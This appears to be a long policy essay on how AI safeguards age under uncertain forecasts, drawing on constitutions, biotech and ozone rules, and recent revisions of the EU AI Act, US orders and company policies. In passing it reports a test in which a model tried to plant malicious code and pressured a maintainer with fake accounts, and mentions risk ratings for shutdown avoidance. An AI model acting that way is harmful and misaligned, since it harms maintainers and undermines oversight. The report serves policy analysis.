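| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date by which AI could do every task moved earlier by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT's release. Before that, it may have been getting later. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites an older survey, with different respondents, in which the median expert chose a date between 2040 and 2050.

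The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than that year of news did. In 2023, some respondents were asked how likely machines were to reach the milestone by a given year, and their answers put the even chance 34 years away. Others were asked for the year when the milestone would reach a given probability, and their answers put it 17 years away. A legislature that asked these researchers how long its rule had to last could have doubled the answer by asking for a probability instead of a year. Stranger still, respondents put the dates for tasks and occupations about 70 years apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks.

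By 2026 forecasters differed widely. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 as the date when AI would outperform most skilled professionals at desk work. A smaller group, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, expected AI research to be automated much sooner. Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after his previous estimate (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected AI researchers better than any human team to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). These milestones differ, but they are similar enough that founders could not write one timetable to suit both groups.

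### A rule written around a test

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is a test of expert-level questions from many academic fields. When it came out in early 2025, the best AI system answered 8 per cent correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with tools. That is a rise of about three percentage points a month, although the tools may account for part of it.

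Suppose that in early 2025 a legislature had required a licence for any system scoring above 40 per cent. Its members would have assumed that such systems were some years away and would be rare, so a small office could examine each one at length. They would also have assumed that the score separated dangerous systems from harmless ones. Less than two years later, a product on general sale scored far above the threshold. The office would have had to examine ordinary commercial releases, and companies would have had good reason to call the rule absurd.

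An exemption would have held up just as badly. If the legislature had left biology advice unregulated because chatbots could not answer graduate-level questions, the exemption would have stayed in force even after chatbots could answer them.

The test measures academic knowledge, and the danger from AI need not grow at the same rate as its scores. Epoch AI questions how far such scores reflect AI's effects on society. The jump from 8 to 74.2 per cent shows how quickly one number can lose its meaning, but not that a whole safeguard would become useless. It does suggest that the drift term in the economic illustration made fixed rules look better than they should, because it assumed random changes that partly cancel out, whereas AI's test scores have mostly moved in one direction.

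### Early warnings and their dates

Some people foresaw kinds of danger from AI long before there were chatbots to test. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control eventually. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

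Wiener's warning fits recent events best. In a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The model was pursuing a task its testers had set, but by means they did not want. When the institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks.

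The evidence for Good's idea is more recent and less direct. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. These estimates describe machines helping people to improve machines, which is the start of Good's process but not the runaway he described.

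Turing's prediction has not come true, as no model has taken control of anything on the scale he had in mind. In the nearest sign among the scored forecasts, OpenAI raised its own rating of "model autonomy", which covers the ability to avoid being shut down, from low to medium in 2025. The rating describes what a model might be able to do.

Their predictions of dates were less accurate. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He also believed that human survival depended on building one early, so a founder who trusted his account of the danger would have been advised to hurry rather than wait.

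These warnings are also easy to admire because people pick them in hindsight, when they tend to remember the good ones and forget the others. In 1950 Wiener predicted that automatic factories would soon bring unemployment far worse than in the depression of the 1930s. That unemployment did not come, and people who praise his foresight about machines' purposes seldom mention the prediction.

The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, grades all of the previous year's predictions in each edition, so nobody can pick out only the successes afterwards. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These are one-year predictions about the industry, not warnings of disaster, so their success rate can't be applied to the warnings of Turing and the others. A fairer test of warnings would be to count how many of all the AI dangers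 that specialists named in 2015, including the forgotten ones, had appeared by 2025.

Forecasts of AI can be wrong about what will happen as well as when. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a widely read 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It marks three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade away. A safeguard that regulated only a few companies with closed models would have relied on that prediction, and changing the safeguard's dates would not have fixed the problem.

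### General aims and numerical limits

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of their scenario's descriptive predictions were on pace, but that progress was slower than its numerical predictions. This only partly supports having founders fix general aims and leave the numbers to successors, because a loosely worded prediction is easier to mark as correct, especially for the people who made it. A general aim such as "AI must stay under human control" will not be out of date in 2035, but it is too vague for an inspector to check.

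The predictions about OpenAI's risk ratings are more informative. In 2023 the company listed four kinds of danger and described each level of risk. For biological and similar weapons, the "high" level included a model that gives anyone with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. At the start of 2025 the median forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating to "high" that year, and it did. The forecasters had misjudged the timing, but testers could still apply the description whenever a model met it, because it contained no date or test score.

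The weakness is that somebody has to decide whether a model has met the description. In this case the company that made the model decided, and many forecasters expected it to understate the risk. A numerical limit leaves less room for that because a judge or a rival can read a number. Waldron's point about judges who have to interpret abstract principles also applies here.

The fourth danger on the list was persuasion. Forecasters gave a 40 per cent chance that its rating would rise from medium to high, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question was never resolved. Persuasion experiments the following year suggest that the danger remained. A general aim can therefore disappear even faster than a number becomes obsolete if the people it restrains are free to delete it. Founders who want an aim to last would have to protect the aim itself and name someone independent to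 apply it.

### When the danger comes early or late

If a forecast underestimates how fast AI will advance, a rule based on it will probably have some details wrong, but the error can strengthen the case for having a rule. Suppose that in 2022 a legislature had considered safeguards for AI with the mathematical ability of an Olympiad medallist. Its advisers put the chance of such AI by 2025 at about one in 40, and it decided to wait. When AI reached that level in 2025, the legislature would have had no rule, inspectors or agreed tests. If it had acted in 2022, it would have had all three, although the numbers in the rule would probably have been wrong.

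Forecasts that overestimate the pace of AI progress cause a different problem for safeguards that expire. If founders expect a dangerous period to end in three years, they may set a safeguard to expire then. At 65 to 75 per cent of the expected pace, the same developments would take four to about four and a half years, so the safeguard would end a year or more too soon. Founders could avoid this by tying the expiry to a safety finding instead of a date, as long as someone trustworthy made the finding.

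A danger that hasn't appeared by the forecast date may never appear, in which case the safeguard has been a burden with no benefit. After three years without an accident, successors who want to repeal the safeguard will say that the founders were wrong about the danger, and its defenders will say that the founders were wrong only about the date. The lack of accidents is consistent with both explanations, but it could also mean that the safeguard is working.

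## How constitutions and early technology rules have aged

Founders who expect to be wrong can still write a rule that later people can repair. Constitutions make up the largest part of the record of how such repairs have gone, since nearly every country has written at least one and many have written several.

### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 national constitutions that took effect between 1789 and 2006. By the end of that period, countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. The average lifespan was 17 years overall, 32 in Western Europe and 12.4 in Latin America. Half the constitutions were gone by age 18, and only 19 per cent reached 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the age by which half were gone at 19, the same number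 of years Jefferson proposed as the term for every law.

Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted longer. Elkins and colleagues measured ease of amendment from each constitution's procedure, including how many bodies had to agree and by what majority. They estimated how often a country with that procedure would amend its constitution if everything else about it were average. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Courts with the power to reinterpret the text also cut the risk of replacement in any year by about 43 per cent.

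Flexibility arguably matters more when conditions change quickly. A rigid constitution may do well if it suits its society at the start and little changes afterwards. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to details of the railway and telegraph systems, which would be of little use to a modern government.

Two of the three authors later qualified the finding about amendment procedures. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014) reports that a country's amendment culture (its habit of amending) predicts constitutional change better than the formal rule does. If so, founders have less control over how hard their rule will be to change than the 2007 figures suggest, because a two-thirds requirement may block nearly all amendments in one country and very few in another.

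### Survival and good judgment

A constitution can last a long time without being wise, and part of the link between easy amendment and survival comes from how Elkins and colleagues count. They count a constitution as surviving, however much it changes, if politicians follow its amendment procedure, and as having ended if they ignore it. South Korea, for example, has rewritten its entire constitution by amendment. Such cases are rare. Across 92 features of the texts, amended constitutions closely resembled the earlier version (a correlation of 0.98), while replacements resembled their predecessors much less (0.53).

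A bigger problem is that a constitution can survive by losing the limits it was meant to impose. Elkins and colleagues argue that the main threat to constitutions is a president or other chief executive who wants more power than the text allows. If amendment is easy, the executive changes those limits and keeps the rest of the text. Otherwise, the executive may discard the whole document.

Limits on presidents' terms have led to both outcomes. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and wrote another. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who wanted to stay longer got their legislatures to amend the limit instead, so their constitutions count as survivors. Brazil's president got his amendment even though the constitution by then required a three-fifths majority in two consecutive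 votes, which is not far below the two-thirds in the example of the computation limit.

Easy amendment has also let successors correct founders' mistakes. Norway's constitution turned 200 in 2014, an age very few constitutions have reached. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton attribute its long life to how easy it is to amend. Later parliaments repealed its original bans on Jews and Jesuits. The same kind of procedure therefore removed an unjust rule in Norway and a check on presidential power in Brazil, and both changes count as successes if constitutions are judged only by how long they survive.

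### Recombinant DNA

Rules for new technologies are closer to AI safeguards, because their founders were guessing about a danger that nobody had yet measured. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from two different sources. Some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, and in 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend part of the work. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Paul Berg, Maxine Singer, David Baltimore and others organised a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss how to manage the risk. The conference led to guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976.

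The founders could not find out whether the danger was real without doing experiments. The guidelines let most of the work resume, with stricter laboratory precautions for experiments that seemed riskier. Their successors could therefore learn from work that a complete ban would have prevented. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), the NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear.

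However, the founders made the mistake of setting out no clear process for revising the guidelines, so a proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break a fixed code. Revision dragged on through the late 1970s, partly because some members of Congress seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency. The guidelines were then relaxed rapidly in the early 1980s. The caution probably delayed research by no more than two or three years.

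Researchers and the companies that hoped to sell the results gained most directly from the relaxation. Critics had complained about the scientists' role from the start. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared those at Asilomar to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning all such research, including at Harvard and MIT.

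The case against the successors is that people with a stake in the research judged its safety, and that a few years without an accident are weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose laboratories run 30,000 experiments without an accident. The true accident rate is then unlikely to be above one in 10,000, but at that rate a million more experiments would produce about 100 accidents. If one of them could start a pandemic, the clean record would not be reassuring enough.

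The successors relaxed the rules in stages, which counts in their favour. Strict precautions can explain a clean record at first, but that explanation becomes less likely if the record stays clean after several rounds of loosening. People without a stake in the work also judged it. Cambridge paused some of the experiments and asked a panel of residents to hear scientists on both sides. Early in 1977 the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra precautions. Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, which makes it less likely that the American rules were loosened because the industry had captured one agency, although each country may also have feared losing the new industry to the others.

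The relaxation therefore looks mostly like learning. It was learning about the danger itself, which was the reason for having the rules.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The British limit on embryo research has had a different history, because it hardly restricted scientists' work for its first 26 years. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), nobody may grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. The primitive streak is a line of cells that shows where the body will form. Many other countries that permit embryo research have adopted the same limit.

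Warnock wanted a rule that inspectors could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14". She denied that the committee had chosen the number at random, but accepted that it was somewhat arbitrary. Her explanation is a good argument for having a clear number but a weak one for choosing 14, because 28 days would also be easy to count.

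Warnock's committee did not know that anyone would be able to break the 14-day limit on growing embryos. According to *Human embryo research*, an article by the law firm Bristows, growing them for longer would have been "purely imaginary" to the committee, but it has been feasible since 2016. Pressure for change soon followed, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its flat prohibition on exceeding the limit and called for public discussion of the question.

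British law has required researchers to destroy human embryos at 14 days since 1990. In 2024 the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, recommended extending the limit to 28 days, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports. In 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, noted that researchers can now keep embryos alive for longer than 14 days but destroy them at that point because the law requires it. In December of that year, the council recommended a 30-day limit.

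Successors have learned that embryos can be cultured for longer and that doing so might help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders. Keeping the limit now means giving up more potential knowledge. But unlike what the biologists learned about recombinant DNA, these facts do not undermine the original reason for the restriction. Nobody has discovered that a 20-day embryo matters less morally than Warnock's committee believed, so someone who thought in 1984 that experiments on older embryos were wrong, whatever their benefits, has no new reason to change their mind.

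The scientists who want to do the experiments would gain most directly from extending the limit, and at least one critic has accused them of something close to capture. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics, responds to the 30-day proposal in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body recommending extension*. She points out that the public was moved by the prospect of medical benefits it had heard about from scientists. In the early days of embryo research, she writes, scientists promised that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases, and decades later these claims seem exaggerated. She also doubts that the limit was ever a real moral constraint, since scientists began asking for an extension when keeping embryos alive for longer started to seem feasible.

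The HFEA, as the regulator is known, reported that others accept the current limit but want more research on the first 14 days before anyone extends it. Competition adds pressure to act quickly, whether or not the old rule was sound. BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations* reports that the Nuffield Council's own director warned that Britain risks "falling behind" if its rules do not keep up with the science.

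Supporters of an extension can reply that the founders never weighed the benefits of studying the third and fourth weeks, because nobody could study them then. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that campaigns for an extension, adds that the limit discourages even research that would stop just short of 14 days. It cites polls from 2017 and 2022 and a public dialogue in 2023 as evidence that the public is open to change. The Nuffield Council's review included a meeting of about 110 people broadly representative of the population. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher who supports the proposal, agrees that this is a decision for society rather than a scientific one.

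Smajdor's criticism is serious, because even a well-chosen panel will reach a poor conclusion if its information is slanted. Her comparison with earlier promises suggests a remedy. Before a panel meets, someone independent could list what researchers promised in the past and when, and check how much came true. The panel could then use that record to judge how far to trust the new promises.

The limit is arguably too strict for embryos, and it has also become too narrow. Scientists can now make models of embryos from stem cells, without fertilisation. British law does not cover these models, although they may come to resemble real embryos and might one day be able to feel pain. The Nuffield Council wants the law to treat them separately and ban implanting them in a womb. Counting them as embryos would also cause problems, and a similar reading of the law in Australia has effectively stopped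 the research there.

Parliament could have changed the limit at any time by simple majority, but has kept it for the ten years since it began to restrict research. This shows that an ordinary law can stay in place without special protection. However, the pressure to change it was modest, since a few research groups wanted the change and no large industry depended on it.

### The Montreal Protocol

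Successors can also make a rule stricter, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer was designed for this. Governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in September 1987 to reduce the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, and of some related substances. They knew that ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring, but scientists had not yet settled why. The original text required countries to cut their use of CFCs in steps to half of the 1986 level. The last cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority of the countries voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided to stop it.

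The treaty also made further tightening fairly easy. Normally, a country is bound by a change to a treaty only after it has ratified the change, which usually requires a vote in its parliament. Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol* provides a shorter route, called an adjustment, for substances already on the treaty's lists:

1. Experts assess the latest evidence.
2. A proposal goes to every member country at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it.
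3. The countries try to agree by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, and it must include most of the developing countries present and most of the others.
4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after official notice goes out.

Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* shows that the members used both procedures at their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen.

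The parties to the Montreal Protocol made their first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, replacing the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), these took effect on 7 March 1991. In Copenhagen the parties moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records another round, which they adopted in December 1995 and which took effect the following August.

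By 1990 scientists had traced the Antarctic losses to chlorine from CFCs, so successors knew much more about the danger than the founders had. They could hardly be accused of impatience, because they accepted costs earlier than the treaty had required. Capture by industry is a more plausible charge, since a company with a substitute ready to sell gains from a faster phase-out, and its government has a vote. The requirement for expert assessments makes it harder, though not impossible, to pass off commercial interest as science.

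The main objection to adjustments is that they can bind a country without its parliament's consent. In 1991, a parliament that had ratified a 50 per cent cut in 1988 found its country bound to a complete phase-out it had not voted on. Defenders can answer that the parliament accepted the procedure when it ratified the treaty, and that it covers only listed substances. A country can also withdraw on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years. But withdrawal is a drastic way to object to a single date, and few governments would want to be the one that left.

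The treaty handles obsolescence better than the other two rules did. Its founders fixed the aim and the list of substances, but left the numbers to successors who would know more. They also specified how to change the numbers and what evidence to use. A similar clause in the biologists' 1976 guidelines might have prevented some of their delays.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

Like the forecasting record, these cases suggest that founders often fail to foresee what matters. The biologists feared a danger that did not appear, Warnock's committee did not foresee a technique that would make its limit burdensome, and the ozone negotiators asked for too small a cut. In two of the three cases, successors who were free to revise the rule seem to have improved it, and the third rule is still under debate. Three well-known cases are a small sample, though.

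The record is much weaker evidence about corruption. Scientists and companies did all the persuading when the rules on DNA, embryos and CFCs were revised, and their opponents could see who was speaking and what they stood to gain. Even so, Smajdor worries that the public heard about the benefits of embryo research only from those who wanted to do it. In a debate over an AI safeguard, AI systems could do much of the persuading, and the public might hear about the benefits of AI from the product itself.

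Much less money was at stake as well. When the NIH wrote its guidelines, companies based on recombinant DNA barely existed. Legislators who revise an AI safeguard will face some of the world's richest companies, so they may not behave as well as earlier successors did.

AI also changes faster. If governments used the ozone treaty's procedure to lower a limit on training computation, the change would take about 14 months, with six months' notice before the vote and about eight months before the decision took effect. At the rates Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 4 to 120 in that time. An adjustment would also cover only what the treaty already listed. If developers found a way to make systems more dangerous without using more training computation, covering it would require an amendment, which each country would have to ratify. Founders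 could reduce the delay by scheduling automatic tightening and requiring a large majority to stop it, as the ozone negotiators did with their 50 per cent cut.

The closest historical parallel to a technology that influences its own regulators may be a president subject to a term limit. A president can use patronage, publicity and a party to influence the legislators who decide whether he may stay in office. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia succeeded in this, but no Mexican president has served a second term under the constitution of 1917. Elkins and colleagues attribute that constitution's survival largely to its enormous legitimacy. Public attachment can therefore protect a limit even when the people it restrains have power over those who could remove it. Without that attachment, a difficult amendment procedure may not be enough. An AI safeguard would need similar support from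 people who understood its purpose, but AI may be able to change their opinions.

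## AI safeguards that have already been revised

Governments and companies have already revised several AI safeguards, often within two or three years of writing them. For each revision, one can ask whether the revisers cited new evidence, whether anyone without a stake supported them, what they gained, and whether someone could later undo the change. The first three answers help to show whether the revisers had learned something or given in to pressure, and the fourth shows how serious a mistake would be.

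### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put duties on risky ones, such as ranking job applicants. Large language models fit badly into this scheme because the same model can rank applicants, write poems and explain chemistry. The draft had no rules for these general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament and national governments were still working on the text, and by December 2023 they had agreed to add a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

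Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The new evidence was public, since anyone could try ChatGPT for free. Researchers outside the companies had argued for including such models in the EU's AI Act, but most of the visible pressure was against the new duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead, and Mistral, a French developer with a former French digital minister among its advisers, had lobbied for lighter rules. The Council, where the governments vote, requires a qualified majority. This supermajority requirement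 came close to helping those who wanted less protection, because the three countries could have blocked the text with the support of a fourth.

The Act also gives successors ways to correct the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to change it when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the stricter class because of its abilities or number of users, for example after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. However, the Commission can use the same procedure to raise the threshold as to lower it, so it can also weaken the safeguard.

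### How a fixed threshold decays

The negotiators settled on 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, when only the most capable models were near it. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, an ability that needed 10²⁵ operations then would need 10²⁵ / 3ⁿ after *n* years, or about 1.2 × 10²³ after four years.

The estimates Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also uses threefold in a worked example, which explains that doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' gains into one. At threefold a year, efficiency alone would then improve ninefold each year.

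| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 1.2 × 10²³ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | about 13 months |

In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Even at the slowest rate, by the end of 2027 a developer could match the models that worried the negotiators with barely more computation than that, about one-eightieth of the amount at which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

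The threshold also covers models that have become ordinary. Companies keep using more computation, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵. Meanwhile, the threshold misses small models that can do what the frontier models of 2023 did. Raising it would exclude more of the ordinary models but miss more of the small ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. The Commission's power to classify models by their abilities is a better remedy, although officials have to notice a model before they can classify it.

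### The Act's timetable

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed to postpone the duties until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It argued that companies could not know how to comply without the standards. More than 120 civil society groups called the wider package, which would also loosen data protection rules, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

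The standards were late, as the Commission said, but this reason concerned companies' readiness and not the danger. Nobody had found that hiring software was less likely to treat people unfairly than the founders had thought. Companies also supply many of the experts who write the standards. If the duties wait for the standards, some of those experts have a reason to be slow, and only the final dates limit how much time they can gain. A legislature can restore an earlier date, but that will not help someone whom a faulty system rejected for a job in the meantime.

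### American federal policy

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The Secretary of Commerce could update both thresholds, which made the order easy to keep current. But it hardly bound successors, because a later president could revoke it with a signature.

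President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Another order three days later made it American policy to maintain the country's dominance in AI, and directed officials to look for actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way. This second order cited no test results and no record of what the reporting requirements had cost. AI developers and their investors stood to gain. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns stakes in AI companies, had given Biden's AI policy as one of his reasons for supporting Trump.

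The lack of new evidence doesn't show that anyone was corrupt, though it looks bad. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order. Waldron's argument about disagreement implies that people who thought a rule was wrong when the founders wrote it need no new evidence to repeal it once they win an election. A later president could restore the reporting duty in a day, but the reports that developers would have filed in the meantime would still be missing.

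In June 2026 the same administration partly reversed its position. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a new executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, which gives the government more control over releases than Biden's order did.

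A government that dropped a safeguard and then built a stronger one may well have learned something, but it also gained power over some of the country's most valuable companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials were still withholding details of the framework in early November. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether officials hold back a model because it failed a test or because they have quarrelled with its maker.

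### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. The caps would have kept an enormous fortune from going to a few investors. They also limited how much investors could gain from taking risks with the technology.

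In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring still removed the profit cap when it took effect that October. The nonprofit then held about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

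Sam Altman said a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were several strong ones. OpenAI also needed far more capital than its founders had expected. The competition is real but a weak reason for removing the cap, because if it makes hundredfold returns unlikely, the cap costs investors little and OpenAI could have kept it. Investors evidently did want the old structure changed, though perhaps partly because of its complexity. SoftBank could have cut its promised $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

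The new rule leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse off in the extreme case that the cap was meant for. In an invented example, investors' and employees' capped claims total $2 trillion. If the company eventually pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the old rule and about $260 billion under the new one. If the company pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $8 trillion under the old rule and $2.6 trillion under the new one, or somewhat more if it can use a right to extra shares.

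The two attorneys general did not object after winning conditions, including that a safety committee of the nonprofit can stop a release. Their decision was independent, but their task was to protect a charity's assets and purpose, and they did not have to decide whether the cap was a good safeguard. This revision is also the hardest to undo, because OpenAI would have to buy out the people who now own ordinary shares or persuade them to accept a new cap.

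### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's latest rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

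Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces how it broadened. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

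Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years, and Anthropic (2026) lists the changes in a public version history. In two of the smaller changes, the company relaxed a requirement it was struggling to meet, though the explanations for both are plausible. In 2024 it finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

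The largest revision, Version 3.0, came on 24 February 2026 and dropped the language that implied a pause. Anthropic promised to keep the ASL-3 protections as a minimum whatever its competitors did. It turned stricter measures, such as security against hackers working for governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start from a high standard that it could lower if others did not match it, and now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. In return, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals, which it calls non-binding.

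In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. Longer studies took so long that stronger models had arrived before they ended.
- Politicians had turned against regulation, so a warning from one company was unlikely to bring the others along.
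- One company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes the strictest level of security as "currently not possible".

Anthropic had learned something about its rule and about politics, but it had not learned that the danger was smaller. It could say only that it did not know how large the risk was, whereas the biologists who relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA could point to years of experiments in which the feared accidents had not happened.

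Karnofsky adds that the limits in Anthropic's old policy gave the people who measured the danger a reason to find less of it. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. The economic models of delegation leave out this effect, because they assume that a limit restricts what successors do without affecting how honestly they look at the evidence.

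Anthropic could have dealt with this by keeping the penalty and letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 requires outside review of its risk reports only in certain cases, and Williams and Freund object that the company still largely grades itself. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company, based on its own comparison, was three months early in meeting a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards. Later revisions moved partly towards outside control. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

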